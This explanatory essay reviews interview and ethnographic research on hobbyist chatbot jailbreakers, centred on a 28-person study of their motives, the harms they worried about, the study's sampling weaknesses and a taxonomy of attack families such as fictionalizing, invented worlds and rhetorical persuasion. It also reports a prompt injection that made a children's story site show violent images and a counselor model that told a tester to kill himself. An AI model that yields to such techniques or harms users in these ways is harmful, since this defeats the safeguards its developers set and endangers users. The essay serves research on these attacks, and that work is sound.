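# Hobbyist jailbreakers of language models: what interviews and ethnographies have found

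## What jailbreaking is and how researchers study the people who do it

Jailbreaking a chatbot means getting it to produce something that its maker trained or instructed it to refuse. The jailbreak is the input that does this, usually a single message but sometimes a whole conversation. Criminals and paid security professionals jailbreak chatbots, but hobbyists do a good deal of it too, because they are curious, bored or irritated by a refusal, or because they want a funny result to show their friends. Researchers began interviewing these hobbyists in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

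### Why a chatbot refuses

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. This first stage of training gives the model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, but no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers later add layers of *safeguards*, which are the further training, instructions and filters that make a chatbot refuse some requests.

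The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse such requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they build their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Filters separate from the model scan what the user types and what the model writes, and can block either.

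OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, says the model should obey users and developers (the businesses that build products on it) except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion". A safe completion is roughly as much help as the model can safely give. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers usually put their instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that the software places before whatever the user types.

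Suppose a furniture shop puts a customer-service bot on its website and tells it, in the system prompt, to discuss only orders, deliveries and returns. A customer asks for a limerick about a cat, and the bot declines. The customer keeps chatting, joking and rephrasing the request until, around the tenth message, the bot writes the limerick. This harms nobody, but the customer has still got the bot to do what the shop told it not to do. More serious jailbreaks work in much the same way, except that there is a better reason for the refusal.

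Coaxing can work because models learn from examples, and a model that behaves well on everything it met in training can still behave badly on something new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of languages that are rare in the training data, in which chatbots are more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they can't fix a weakness until someone finds it. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Refusing every doubtful request isn't a good solution, since stronger safeguards can make a chatbot less useful.

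### From phones to chatbots

The word "jailbreaking" came to chatbots from phones. It may go back further, to Unix systems, where a "jail" confined a program to one part of the file system. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their handsets to remove restrictions that Apple had built in. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) recall in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* that some owners only wanted to change the background image, while others wanted pirated software.

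Phone jailbreaking was popular, but very few people could do it from scratch, because finding the necessary software flaws took specialists. Everybody else ran a tool that exploited them. When a small team released one such tool, evasi0n, in February 2013, people downloaded more than seven million copies in four days. It exploited six flaws in Apple's software, and Apple closed four of them the following month.

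Attacks on machine learning used to require the same sort of skill. Researchers had known for years how to make an image classifier label a picture an ostrich by altering it too slightly for a human to notice, but this took mathematics and code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, could be attacked in plain English. It gained more than 100 million users in two months, according to *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). Screenshots of jailbreaks spread on Twitter and Reddit, and whenever a big company released a new model, users published its failures within hours.

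The prompt and the model's reply are both in ordinary language, so someone with no training can write an attack and judge whether it worked. Inie and colleagues call this the first time in history that people could hack a computer without any particular knowledge of computing. The population of attackers was suddenly large and mixed, and researchers could no longer describe it by studying a few specialists.

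### Prompt injection and red teaming

People often say *prompt injection* when they mean jailbreaking, a confusion that Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained about. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of the application developer's. Willison says it requires an application that joins the developer's trusted prompt to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety measures inside the model itself. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them.

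In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its rules. In a clear case of prompt injection, the attack comes from a third party. For example, an employee might upload a PDF from outside the company to an assistant that has access to email and a calendar. If the file contains hidden instructions, the assistant may follow them. The employee has not tried to break anything and is, if anything, the victim.

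The furniture shop case is harder to classify. Most people would call it a jailbreak, because the customer typed the words and wanted the limerick. It also fits the glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025), which defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, meant to get around restrictions on its output. But the shop's software had joined trusted instructions to a customer's untrusted text, which is Willison's test for prompt injection. Specialists also struggle with the distinction. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts how a discussion on X, with Willison and others, changed its writer's mind about the difference. *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), lists prompt injection as one of several strategies inside jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't use "jailbreak" quite as Willison does.

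Researchers also disagree about whether jailbreaking has to involve harm. Bengio and colleagues define it in their glossary as getting harmful content out of a system, which would exclude the limerick. Grosse and Ebert include any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations, even a failed one. Far more people count as jailbreakers under this definition, and Grosse and Ebert wonder whether the word suits ordinary users, most of whom may simply be "exploring a new technology".

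*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Red teamers may use jailbreaks, but they may also look for biased answers or leaked data, which need not involve getting past a refusal. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun and tells no one is not red teaming, at least in NIST's sense of a structured testing effort.

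Inie and colleagues use the term even more broadly. They chose "LLM red teaming" (LLM means large language model) to describe what all their interviewees did, because the attacks were non-malicious, probed the model's limits and drew on shared discoveries. The interviewees did not agree on a name for it. Six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" and only two said "jailbreaking".

### Who counts as a hobbyist

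A hobbyist jailbreaker is someone who jailbreaks mainly in their own time and not as an assigned job. The definition covers any motive, such as having fun, gaining followers, or embarrassing a company.

The line between hobbyist and professional jailbreaking is blurred. The 28 people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed included employees of Microsoft and Google as well as someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most attacked models in their own time, but some belonged to professional red teams, and one said they hoped to be hired to do it. A person could start by playing with a chatbot at night, post the best results for an audience, and a year later take paid work because of those posts, without the hobby ever clearly ending.

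Techniques also pass between hobbyists and professionals. Professional red teamers in the same study looked on Twitter for techniques to use, and AI companies used the public collections that a few prolific enthusiasts had put together. So a sample of "hobbyists" will often include some professionals, and the job a person has since found may affect their account of why they started.

### How researchers study them

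Several studies of jailbreaking, or of attacks on language models more broadly, use interviews to find out why people do it and analyze them with *grounded theory*, a method that builds a theory from the interviews instead of starting from a hypothesis. The researchers attach short labels to passages in the transcripts, group the labels into categories and then work out how the categories relate, for instance which motives lead to which ways of working. Inie and colleagues began with 265 labels and reduced these to 16 categories. Analysis starts after the first interview, so researchers can change later interviews based on what they learn. Inie and colleagues had not planned to ask for live demonstrations, but made them a priority after seeing in the first interview how much concrete examples helped. Watching someone work can also reveal *tacit knowledge*, skill that a person can use but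 cannot fully put into words.

Hobbyist jailbreakers are scattered online, and there is no membership list to draw names from, so researchers often use *snowball sampling*, in which each participant recommends others. They stop at *saturation*, the point at which further interviews add little to the categories already found. Participants recommend people they know, so this method misses anyone who jailbreaks alone and tells nobody. Saturation therefore means only that more interviews within the same circle would have added little, and researchers can't use it to draw conclusions about people outside that circle. Interviewees also have an interest in looking good. Inie and colleagues concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime on a recorded video call, which limits how far the label "non-malicious" can be generalized beyond their sample.

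The researchers mostly decline to give counts. They argue that a study mapping a new activity should include a way of working even if only one person uses it. That is a good reason to include it, but without counts readers can't tell how common each way of working is.

*Online ethnography* is the systematic observation of an online community's posts and exchanges to understand its culture. It avoids some of the problems with self-description, because the researcher sees the jokes, the quarrels over credit and the advice to newcomers as they happen, without an interviewer prompting anyone. But people post for an audience, the researcher cannot observe those who read and never write, and a username reveals little about the person behind it.

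Other researchers collect the prompts themselves. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying largely on tags that users had attached. To check the labels, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts, and they almost always agreed with one another. A collection this large can show which techniques circulate and how they change, but not the motives of the people who wrote the prompts. A bored student and a swindler might post the same text, and Shen and colleagues had no contact with the writers. They also counted accounts rather than people, and one person can run several accounts. Some sources stop being updated, as one website in the collection did in May 2023. The share of jailbreaks, about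 9%, doesn't measure how popular jailbreaking is, because one source was a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking and a different choice of forums would have given a different figure.

In a laboratory task, the researcher sets the goal and watches everyone try, including people who fail and would never have posted the attempt. Researchers can therefore compare novices with experienced users on equal terms, as Yu and colleagues did with 92 participants. But because participants jailbreak at the researcher's request, these tasks reveal little about why people do it on their own, and participants may also go about it differently from people who choose to jailbreak. Inie and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a hacking competition in which entrants nearly always had to make the model print one fixed phrase.

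Journalists' profiles can follow one jailbreaker through years of changing motives, finances and mood, in detail that academic papers usually leave out to protect anonymity. Because reporters choose people who make a good story, a profile is poor evidence of what jailbreakers are typically like, though it is decent evidence that such a life is possible.

All of this work can show what motives and practices exist, but only a representative survey can show how common they are. Such a survey needs a sample that mirrors the population, such as the 3,270 UK adults whom Grosse and Ebert screened by age, gender and ethnicity. It also needs questions that make sense to people who have never thought of themselves as jailbreakers. Grosse and Ebert therefore asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and whether the person had then tried to get the answer anyway. Replies still depend on memory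 and honesty, and a questionnaire mostly counts the reasons its designers thought to list. Grosse and Ebert began with two possible motives for jailbreaking, and they added a third, testing boundaries, because volunteers in a trial run suggested it.

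## Twenty-eight interviews: who took part and why they did it

In December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They asked participants what they called the activity, how they did it and why. Interviews let participants give reasons that the writers of a questionnaire might not have anticipated.

Inie and colleagues posted the first version of the study in November 2023, revised it in December 2024, and published it in PLOS ONE, a peer-reviewed journal, in January 2025. One of the biggest changes in wording is in the passage where they argue that the participants meant no harm.

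### How the interviews worked

The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, and found others by snowball sampling. One or two of the researchers ran each interview by video call and recorded it. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person.

Inie and colleagues published their interview guide with the first version of their paper. The interviewer began by asking what the participant called the activity, then asked for an example, its purpose and what counted as a success. Willing participants shared their screens and demonstrated live. The interviewer suggested some misbehavior, such as a sexist remark or misinformation, and the participant tried to get a model to produce it while thinking aloud. The interviewers explained the aims of the study only afterwards, which often restarted the conversation.

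Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers labelled passages by hand. Two of them labelled the first three interviews together, then brought in a third analyst. The three split ten more interviews between them, labelled another two jointly and discussed their differences. Inie labelled the remaining 13 alone. The 265 labels covered more than 2,000 passages and overlapped a good deal. They included "motivation: curiosity", "goal: no goal" and "mindblown".

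### Who took part

Apart from the weed-farm inventory job, participants' job titles included research scientist, associate professor, penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems at the owner's request), artist, game designer and student. One person was not working. Besides Microsoft and Google, employers included the AI companies Scale AI and Robust Intelligence, and several universities. Inie and colleagues list jobs and employers separately from participant numbers so that readers can't work out who said what.

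Twenty-four of the 28 participants were men. Thirteen participants were in their thirties, six in their twenties, five in their forties and two in their fifties. One was a teenager and one gave no age. Half had a postgraduate degree, and eight of those had a PhD. Two gave high school as their highest education, one had dropped out of community college and one answered "self-taught".

Many were also well known in this small community. Inie and colleagues thank 26 of the 28 by name, including Willison and Kai Greshake, who led an early paper on prompt injection that the study cites. They also thank Riley Goodside, whose findings another participant mentioned when discussing how long attacks last.

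All the interviewees also used models for purposes other than attacking them, such as learning the vocabulary of an unfamiliar subject, playing games and, in one case, finding the perfect recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. The researchers mostly left these uses out of the analysis, though they concede that the two kinds of use are often hard to tell apart and that people learn about a model from both.

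### Many names and a five-part definition

Participants had many names for what they did besides prompt engineering, red teaming and jailbreaking. Four people said "prompt injection", three said "gaming" and three said some version of "hacking". At least 18 other terms came up, including scrying, alchemy and spellcasting, as well as drier ones such as input testing and fairness evaluation. One participant said they would use "a whole bag of words". Another gave no term and instead pointed to a picture they had made, *Promptmancer*, in which a smoking figure with a face like a black skull moves shapes around on a wall without touching them.

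The researchers chose the term "LLM red teaming" and defined the activity by five traits. It is *limit-seeking*, *non-malicious*, *manual*, a *team effort* and dependent on an *alchemist mindset*.

Red teaming differs from ordinary use because it seeks a model's limits. One participant said that prompt engineering is getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming is getting it to do something that you want and its creators don't. Non-malicious means the attackers aren't out to hurt anyone or commit crimes. Manual means a person writes the prompts, whereas other attackers generate them with a program. It is a team effort because people borrow and adapt one another's prompts, even if they have never met. The alchemist mindset is a willingness to carry on without knowing why anything works, which one participant compared to "hacking at something with a machete".

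Some of these traits at least partly reflect what the researchers chose to study. They knew about automated attacks but excluded them because they wanted to study people writing prompts by hand, so the activity they describe is naturally manual. The non-malicious trait has a similar problem, with more serious consequences.

They also give a one-sentence definition that fits some of their own participants badly. It describes red teaming as the semi-structured use of techniques to deliberately generate adversarial content, and the sharing of the results with peers "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge". Someone who makes a chatbot write a filthy poem, laughs and closes the window has pushed at a limit, by hand and without malice, but has shared nothing. Several participants' stories sound closer to this example than to the definition.

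Companies have since used narrower definitions. Derczynski also works for the chip maker NVIDIA, whose *Defining LLM Red Teaming* lists the five traits but strengthens "non-malicious" to "never malicious". For its own work, however, NVIDIA defines red teaming as "systematically testing" models, and systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and risky behavior. This definition leaves out play and the attacker's intentions, and it requires the testing to be systematic. Most of the 28 interviewees had no organized way of tracking their prompts or results, and many thought they should.

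### Curiosity, fun and worry

Inie and colleagues separate motives from goals. A motive, as they use the word, comes from a person's past experiences and makes them want to pursue something. A goal lies in the future, and the person can tell whether they have reached it. For example, boredom might motivate someone whose goal is to get a chatbot to swear.

They also separate *intrinsic* motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, from *extrinsic* motivation, doing it for a reward or some other purpose. Most participants had mainly intrinsic motives and attacked models in their own time. In the study, "most" means more than 14 people, "many" and "several" mean seven to 13, "some" means four to six, and "few" means two or three.

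Curiosity motivated much of the activity. One participant said he would wonder whether a model would do some particular thing and fall into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error". He could get trapped for an hour or two in something he hadn't really meant to try. Others had more serious questions in mind. One was trying to work out how the technology would affect him, and another said he had never in his career met anything in such an ethical gray area. Some participants were making art and treated the models as a new medium.

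Most participants jailbroke models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Surprise was a large part of the enjoyment, even when an attempt failed. One participant wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel character. When he didn't get it, he asked for a story in which the two sit down in the woods and discuss their feelings. The model wrote that story, with manly hugs, and he found it funnier than the fight would have been.

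Many participants also worried about what might happen if nobody attacked these systems in the open. One did not want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or anybody else to believe that OpenAI had its models under control. He wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Another hoped to help establish some good practices in a field that had hardly any.

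The researchers count worry as an intrinsic motive, but by their own definition it would fit better as an extrinsic one. A person who jailbreaks a model to change people's minds about AI has a further purpose, and might not enjoy the jailbreaking at all. Fun alone would still support the claim that most participants were mainly intrinsically motivated.

### Work, jobs and an audience

The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some participants worked on a company's red team, and some were researchers in security, safety or language processing, so attacking models was part of their job or close to it. Others hoped it would become their job. One said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this," and called this a banal answer. A participant who worked in language processing felt he had to understand the new models quickly to stay employed.

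Many participants mentioned social credit, either for adding something useful to the discussion or through likes and shares. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. A chatbot would probably not refuse that request, so this may not have been a jailbreak, but a good joke may earn as much credit from an audience as a jailbreak does.

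The social motive came up partly because the interviewers asked about it. Their guide includes a question about external motivating factors, with the note "maybe just a cool story". Asking was sensible, since people may not volunteer that they like attention, but it makes the social motive hard to compare with motives participants raised themselves.

For a later study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed a more professional group of 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attacks for testing models. These practitioners had a different mix of motives, which included filling technical or regulatory gaps.

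### What they were trying to get

Participants' goals fell into three groups: playing games, making content to post, and discovering risks. Having a goal helped people come up with methods. One participant said the hard part was finding something worth doing, and that once somebody gave him an actual goal, he was "full of ideas".

In the games, players know the target beforehand and try to get the model to say it. The targets participants mentioned were mostly lurid or silly, such as a suggestion of cannibalism, instructions for raising the dead, ways to evade tax or a recipe for an illegal drug. Another was an explanation of how to turn the world into paper clips, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. One participant set these challenges for his friends and family.

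Other participants wanted something to publish, such as a social media post, a blog article or a piece of performance art. One had done improvisational comedy and saw the process as play, from getting the output to publishing it and bantering with people who replied. His case shows why it helps to distinguish motives from goals, since he posted for fun while some people post to get attention.

The third group of goals was similar to those of a company's red team. Participants looked for bias, toxic language, false statements and security holes such as leaked passwords. Both hobbyists and professionals hoped that exposing these problems would keep them out of future systems. One participant wanted developers to know about prompt injection because there were some applications they shouldn't build while it had no fix.

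### Which harms they took seriously

The interviewers didn't ask directly about harm, but participants kept raising it. Several doubted that the outputs the press covered most, such as offensive remarks, were the most harmful. One said that a customer-service bot shouldn't insult people, but that this was a commercial matter and he was "less convinced it's of sort of deep theoretical importance". Another didn't think it mattered if an AI said racist things, but did think it mattered whether a developer who tried to prevent this could succeed. The harms that participants stressed most often were misinformation, automated hacking and how easy it was to break into any system that relied on ordinary language.

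Other participants were concerned about models that reinforce bias or work less well for some groups of people. One thought it was silly to squabble over whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots", because nobody knew how to solve either problem.

Inie and colleagues drew two distinctions from these remarks. The first is whether the user is trying to get harmful content. Someone who spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into saying something vile is unlikely to be shocked when it does, but the same words could do real damage to somebody who had asked an innocent question. One participant who was testing a counselor model told it about some ordinary problems, and it replied that he should probably kill himself.

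Intention doesn't always matter, though. If a model reveals sensitive information after twenty messages, the leak is dangerous however hard the user had to work for it.

The second distinction is between harm to the user and harm to other people. If someone gets a private chatbot to say something rude and nobody else sees it, one participant asked, "who cares, right?" He was much more concerned about social media bots that people could trick into insulting strangers. He also described a website that wrote illustrated children's stories. Someone to whom he had explained prompt injection tried it on the site, which then displayed pictures of people having their heads cut off.

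Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of case, shown here with some of the participants' examples.

| | The user is affected | Other people are affected |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants harmful output | Tax evasion methods, drug recipes, cheating at homework | Automated hacking, phone scams, spam, bullying |
| The user does not want it | Suggestions of self-harm, false information, violent or sexual content | Reinforced bias, worse performance for some groups |

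The distinctions help explain how the participants could seek out terrible outputs and still regard themselves as harmless. In their view, the outputs affected only themselves. The weakness is that the researchers sort cases by who is immediately affected, so they class ideas for crimes as harm to the user, who reads them. The scheme doesn't account for the victim if the user then commits one of the crimes.

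### Did they really mean no harm?

The evidence that participants meant no harm is mostly their own word, and the researchers changed how they defended the claim. In the first version, Inie and colleagues called this lack of harmful intent "vanilla attacks". They relied on their impression from "frank, private conversations" and quoted a participant who thought people were too quick to imagine nefarious uses. But he went on to say that lots of harm comes from "pretty vanilla kind of attacks that are not writing malware". He meant that the attacks were ordinary, which isn't evidence that the attackers meant well and, if anything, is a warning about such attacks.

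The published version drops this quotation and is more careful. Inie and colleagues now write that participants had no interest in doing harm "according to themselves", and admit that people would be unlikely to disclose anything illegal. They also argue that they studied the open sharing of jailbreaks, and that secret jailbreaking wouldn't count as red teaming, which is by definition the work of "ethical hackers" who imitate real attacks.

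This reply protects the claim by making it true by definition. The researchers chose the name "red teaming" partly because their participants weren't malicious, and then argued that red teaming is inherently non-malicious. If they had interviewed a swindler, they could have said that he wasn't red teaming. Recruitment also favored people without malicious intent, since those who post jailbreaks openly and agree to a recorded interview tend to have little to hide. But openness doesn't prove good intentions, because a person can publish a jailbreak in order to help others misuse it.

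There is still some reason to believe the participants. They admitted to motives that aren't especially noble, such as wanting attention, a job or a laugh, which suggests that they weren't all trying to seem public-spirited. So the interviews are decent evidence that people can jailbreak chatbots regularly and enthusiastically without wanting to hurt anyone, but they don't show how many jailbreakers are like that. The news item from ITU, the IT University of Copenhagen, where Inie and Derczynski worked, opens with a question about the intentions of someone who uses language models for malicious purposes. The study can't answer that question because, as far as anybody knows, it didn't include such a person.

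### Whom the sample missed

Inie and colleagues recruited the most active posters first and then followed their recommendations, so they got experts and minor celebrities. They acknowledge that they studied expert users. "We basically just asked the people who are good at this," Inie told the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan, *LLM red teamers*, 2025).

In the published version, Inie and colleagues defend their sample by adding that the population of people openly posting in the busiest Slack, Discord and Twitter forums was "relatively confined". One participant put the active core at about a dozen people on Twitter. They also say that the interviews had reached saturation. Inie told Dolan that "every interview taught us something new", but this needn't contradict saturation, because a new interview can provide a good story without requiring a new category.

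None of this helps with jailbreakers outside that circle. Some people jailbreak a chatbot simply because they want the answer it refused to give. Grosse and Ebert found that ordinary users commonly jailbreak to get information, as well as out of curiosity and for fun, but Inie and colleagues don't report information seeking as a motive. People who get their answer and move on have little reason to post about it, so a search that started with the most active posters would tend to miss them.

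Women were scarce too. The researchers approached 12 practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The other 24 participants were men, so if all 12 had agreed, they would have made up a third of the sample. As a hypothesis for future research, Inie and colleagues suggest that they found fewer women because jailbreaking is a kind of tinkering, and earlier studies found that women express less interest in tinkering with technology. This might explain why fewer women were posting jailbreaks, but not why eight of the 12 declined to be interviewed. A different group of participants might have given different answers, particularly about whether offensive language matters.

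The interviews are also old for this field. They took place before OpenAI released GPT-4, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot and say that many of the techniques they saw no longer work on the most popular models. Inie told Dolan that the general theory had still held up well. This is plausible for the motives of curiosity and fun, which also drove people to break copy protection on games. The professional motives are more likely to have changed, because there are now more jobs.

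### An interviewee among the analysts

The third analyst was also one of the interviewees. After the two original researchers had labelled the first three interviews, they invited one of those participants to join them because they thought his knowledge of "certain societal perspectives" would be valuable. This was evidently Stray, the second author. Inie and colleagues list him as a participant, and the paper's first version credits the interviewing to Inie and Derczynski alone but the coding to all three.

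An insider like Stray can catch jokes and references that an outsider would miss, and the researchers were open about involving him. But he was helping to interpret the words of fellow jailbreakers, including the evidence on whether they meant well, and he might have been inclined to take a flattering explanation at face value. The other two researchers had already labeled his own interview, so at least that was not left to him alone.

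Arguably a bigger limitation is that 23 of the 28 interviews were each labelled by only one person. The analysts split ten between them, and Inie labelled the other 13 alone. The study gives no measure of agreement between analysts. Researchers using grounded theory often don't calculate one, because they see coding as interpretation and expect people to notice different things. Still, a second reader might have sorted some motives differently, as the odd placement of worry suggests.

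### The case for not counting heads

Inie and colleagues avoided counts for two reasons. They argue that a practice is worth recording even if only one person does it, and that feelings don't come in units that can be added up. If one participant is strongly concerned about the future of society and another is slightly concerned, they don't add up to one and a half concerned participants. Inie also told Dolan that measuring things is useless until researchers know what to measure, so interviews have to come first.

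Inie is right about the order, and the example shows that a headcount is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. But it isn't a reason to avoid counting how many people mentioned something, which the researchers did anyway when they reported the names for the activity and gave "most" and "some" numerical meanings. Their summary also ranks the motives, describing participants as "highly" motivated by curiosity and fun, and only "to some degrees" by concern. Readers need at least rough numbers to check that ranking.

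Counting would also have shown how much of the material came from a few talkative people. In the published lists, one participant is the source of five of the eight games and is credited with seven of the 15 entries on specific harms.

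## How the interviewees explained their methods and hunches

The 28 interviewees were often better at getting past a refusal than at explaining how they had done it. One told Inie and colleagues that he had assured a model he was trying to do the right thing. "Maybe it's reverse psychology," he said, and then, "Anyway, it seems to have worked." He could see the result on his screen but couldn't check his explanation, which didn't seem to bother him.

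Most of the other interviewees also couldn't see inside the models, so they had to guess from the replies what was going on. The interviews are good evidence of what they guessed, but much weaker evidence of whether they were right.

### Walls, cars and captives

Inie and colleagues labelled and grouped the metaphors that participants used for attacking models. The researchers named the groups, so "the model is a fortress" is their summary of participants' remarks about walls, guards and back doors.

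The fortress was the most common metaphor. People who talk about getting around a wall assume that the forbidden answer is already inside and that something separate is blocking the way to it. That is roughly true of a filter, which is separate from the model, but less true of a refusal that the model learned in training. One participant began by describing an "ethics layer" on top of the model, then corrected himself and said that the developers had baked it in. The researchers gave this idea its own group, the model as a cake. A cake can't be separated back into its ingredients, so a person who thinks this way has less reason to expect an unrestricted model behind the wall.

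The next most common metaphor was of the model as an object in space that people could push around, back into a corner or get to fall over. One woman used the image more kindly and spoke of helping the model "not back itself into a corner".

Participants who compared the model to a vehicle talked about steering, hijacking or derailing it. They assumed that a conversation already has a direction and that the user can change it. Others described a landscape, using terms from the mathematics of machine learning. One participant wanted to avoid getting stuck in a "local maximum", a hilltop lower than the highest peak. Someone who improves a prompt through small changes can get stuck when every further small change makes the result worse, even though a completely different prompt would do better. This warning is useful only if similar prompts tend to get similar results.

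Some interviewees wanted to bend or break the model, as if it were a material whose strength they could learn only by stressing it. A few remarks described it more like a deity, which worshippers can't operate but may believe will answer the right words. One participant spoke of "invoking" GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and another said that people had borrowed ideas from religious services.

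The last group treated the model as a captive or servant, but the user's role varied. One participant found it difficult to get the model to "break out", which makes the user a rescuer. Another said he would force it to correct what it had done. A third talked about subjugating AI agents, then asked the interviewers not to single him out for saying so, and they removed his participant number from the quotation.

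Inie and colleagues point out that metaphors can help people think of new approaches but can also influence their reasoning without their noticing. Still, a metaphor doesn't necessarily reflect the speaker's settled theory. Phrases from a single participant appear under the vehicle, object and landscape metaphors, and the researchers list the phrase "boundary crossing" under both fortress and landscape. People probably used whatever image suited the sentence. One participant liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models" but admitted that it made the model sound like a person.

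### Magic as a guard against hype

Inie and colleagues define the activity by five traits. The hardest to pin down is the alchemist mindset, the willingness to carry on without knowing why anything works. The best explanation came from a participant who enjoyed calling prompts spells and models demons, a habit he had picked up in group chats with people on Twitter. He thought it came from a running joke that machine learning is more like alchemy than science, because people mix things together without knowing what they do and see what works.

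He also said, more seriously, that talking this way helped him stay honest and not get "too deep into believing your own hype about these models". Someone who gets a startling answer out of a chatbot may conclude that the model is extraordinary and that they understand it. An impressive technical name for the trick would encourage both beliefs, but by calling it a spell they admit that they can't explain it.

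The same participant disliked the word "toolbox", which several others used, because people generally know what a tool is for. He said he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents.

This is a sensible precaution, but the vocabulary could easily have the opposite effect. A demon has intentions and powers, so someone who forgets the word is a joke may form a more inflated idea of the model than if they had called it a text generator. Talking about magic can also become an excuse for not looking for an explanation when one is available. The study has no evidence on whether people who talked about spells were less prone to hype.

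Some participants used methods that were close to experiments. One wrote the model's hidden instructions himself, including a secret it was supposed to keep, so he could tell whether an attack had extracted the real secret or the model had made something up. Another laid out his tests as a spreadsheet, with approaches along one side and groups of people, such as age groups or religions, along the other, to see where the model was most likely to fail.

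Inie told Dolan that more senior interviewees were more likely to use arcane language. She saw it as a way of describing gaps in understanding and wondered why engineers and scientists were so fond of it. Perhaps senior people have more often seen confident explanations fail, or can admit ignorance without risking their jobs. But the paper doesn't compare vocabulary with seniority, so this is an interviewer's impression of a small group.

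### Summoning and binding

The title *Summon a Demon and Bind It* comes from the same participant's account of how to get a model to do something. He said a person should "summon the thing first and then will it to do something" rather than just start giving orders. The summoning was the opening of the exchange, which set a task or described a scene before the command.

The interviewee's comparison reflects a reasonable idea about language models. A model has learned from text by many different writers and can continue a piece of writing in many voices. What comes earlier in a conversation affects which voice it uses, so he thought about whom he was addressing, so to speak, before he thought about what to ask. "Well, it's magic, right?" he said, and added that no analogy would fit perfectly.

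Inie and colleagues use his remark to explain what counted as success. Hobbyists often wanted the model to do what they asked, whereas professional red teamers were looking for ways in which it failed. The two groups can therefore judge the same conversation differently. If the model finally writes a rude limerick after two hours, the hobbyist has succeeded, but a professional still has to ask whether it would happen again and whether it matters.

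### Five families of approach

The researchers also asked what people did. They read through the 190 passages they had labelled "strategy" and the 134 they had labelled "tool", looking for similarities, then drew up a list of approaches and checked it against the interviews. The list has five families, 12 strategies and 35 techniques, counting one technique twice because it belongs to two strategies. Most of the technique names are the participants' own words, while the researchers invented the names of the strategies and families.

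*Language* is the largest family, with 15 of the 35 entries. These approaches change the form of a request more than its meaning. They rely on the idea that a model reacts to how a text is written, so training that works on one form may not carry over to another. The researchers include prompt injection here because it exploits the difficulty of separating instructions from text that the model should only read. Every participant described some way of adjusting the style of ordinary prose. One thought that spelling and tone mattered because bad questions tend to get bad answers in the text on which models train. He said this was speculation, but the mechanism he proposed could be tested.

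*Rhetoric* means persuading or manipulating a model as one would a person, on the assumption that a model trained on human writing will respond somewhat as a human would. One participant imagined that he was writing for a diligent person with a high school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions. Inie similarly told Dolan that attacking language models is close to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving up information or access. This family also includes neutral-sounding questions meant to bring out a model's stereotypes, which rely on a different assumption, that prejudices in the training data will surface without anyone asking for them.

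In *possible worlds*, the user describes a setting with different ethics or even different laws of physics. People who do this assume that the model tends to keep its writing consistent with the setting, and that what it treats as acceptable will shift to match.

*Fictionalizing* is more modest. It relies on existing genres and characters, and on the model's training data containing many examples that follow their conventions. One participant said that a safety check written in plain language was, to the model, "nothing more than a narrative". If so, the model cannot reliably distinguish a rule about the story from an event in it. This family differs only slightly from possible worlds, and another researcher could reasonably have merged them.

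Users of *stratagems* treat the model as a machine with settings, a limited memory and an element of chance. Some stratagems require no skill with words, such as pressing the button that generates another answer. Others involve asking the model for suggestions, which assumes that its answers about its own behavior can be useful.

The participants used these ideas as working assumptions, so they didn't have to choose between them, even though a model can't literally be a gullible employee, a novelist and a pair of dice all at once. NVIDIA notes that a single input may combine several techniques. When an idea worked, that didn't show it was true. For example, flattery may work on a chatbot that doesn't feel flattered. In human writing, flattery is often followed by cooperation, and the model may just be continuing the pattern.

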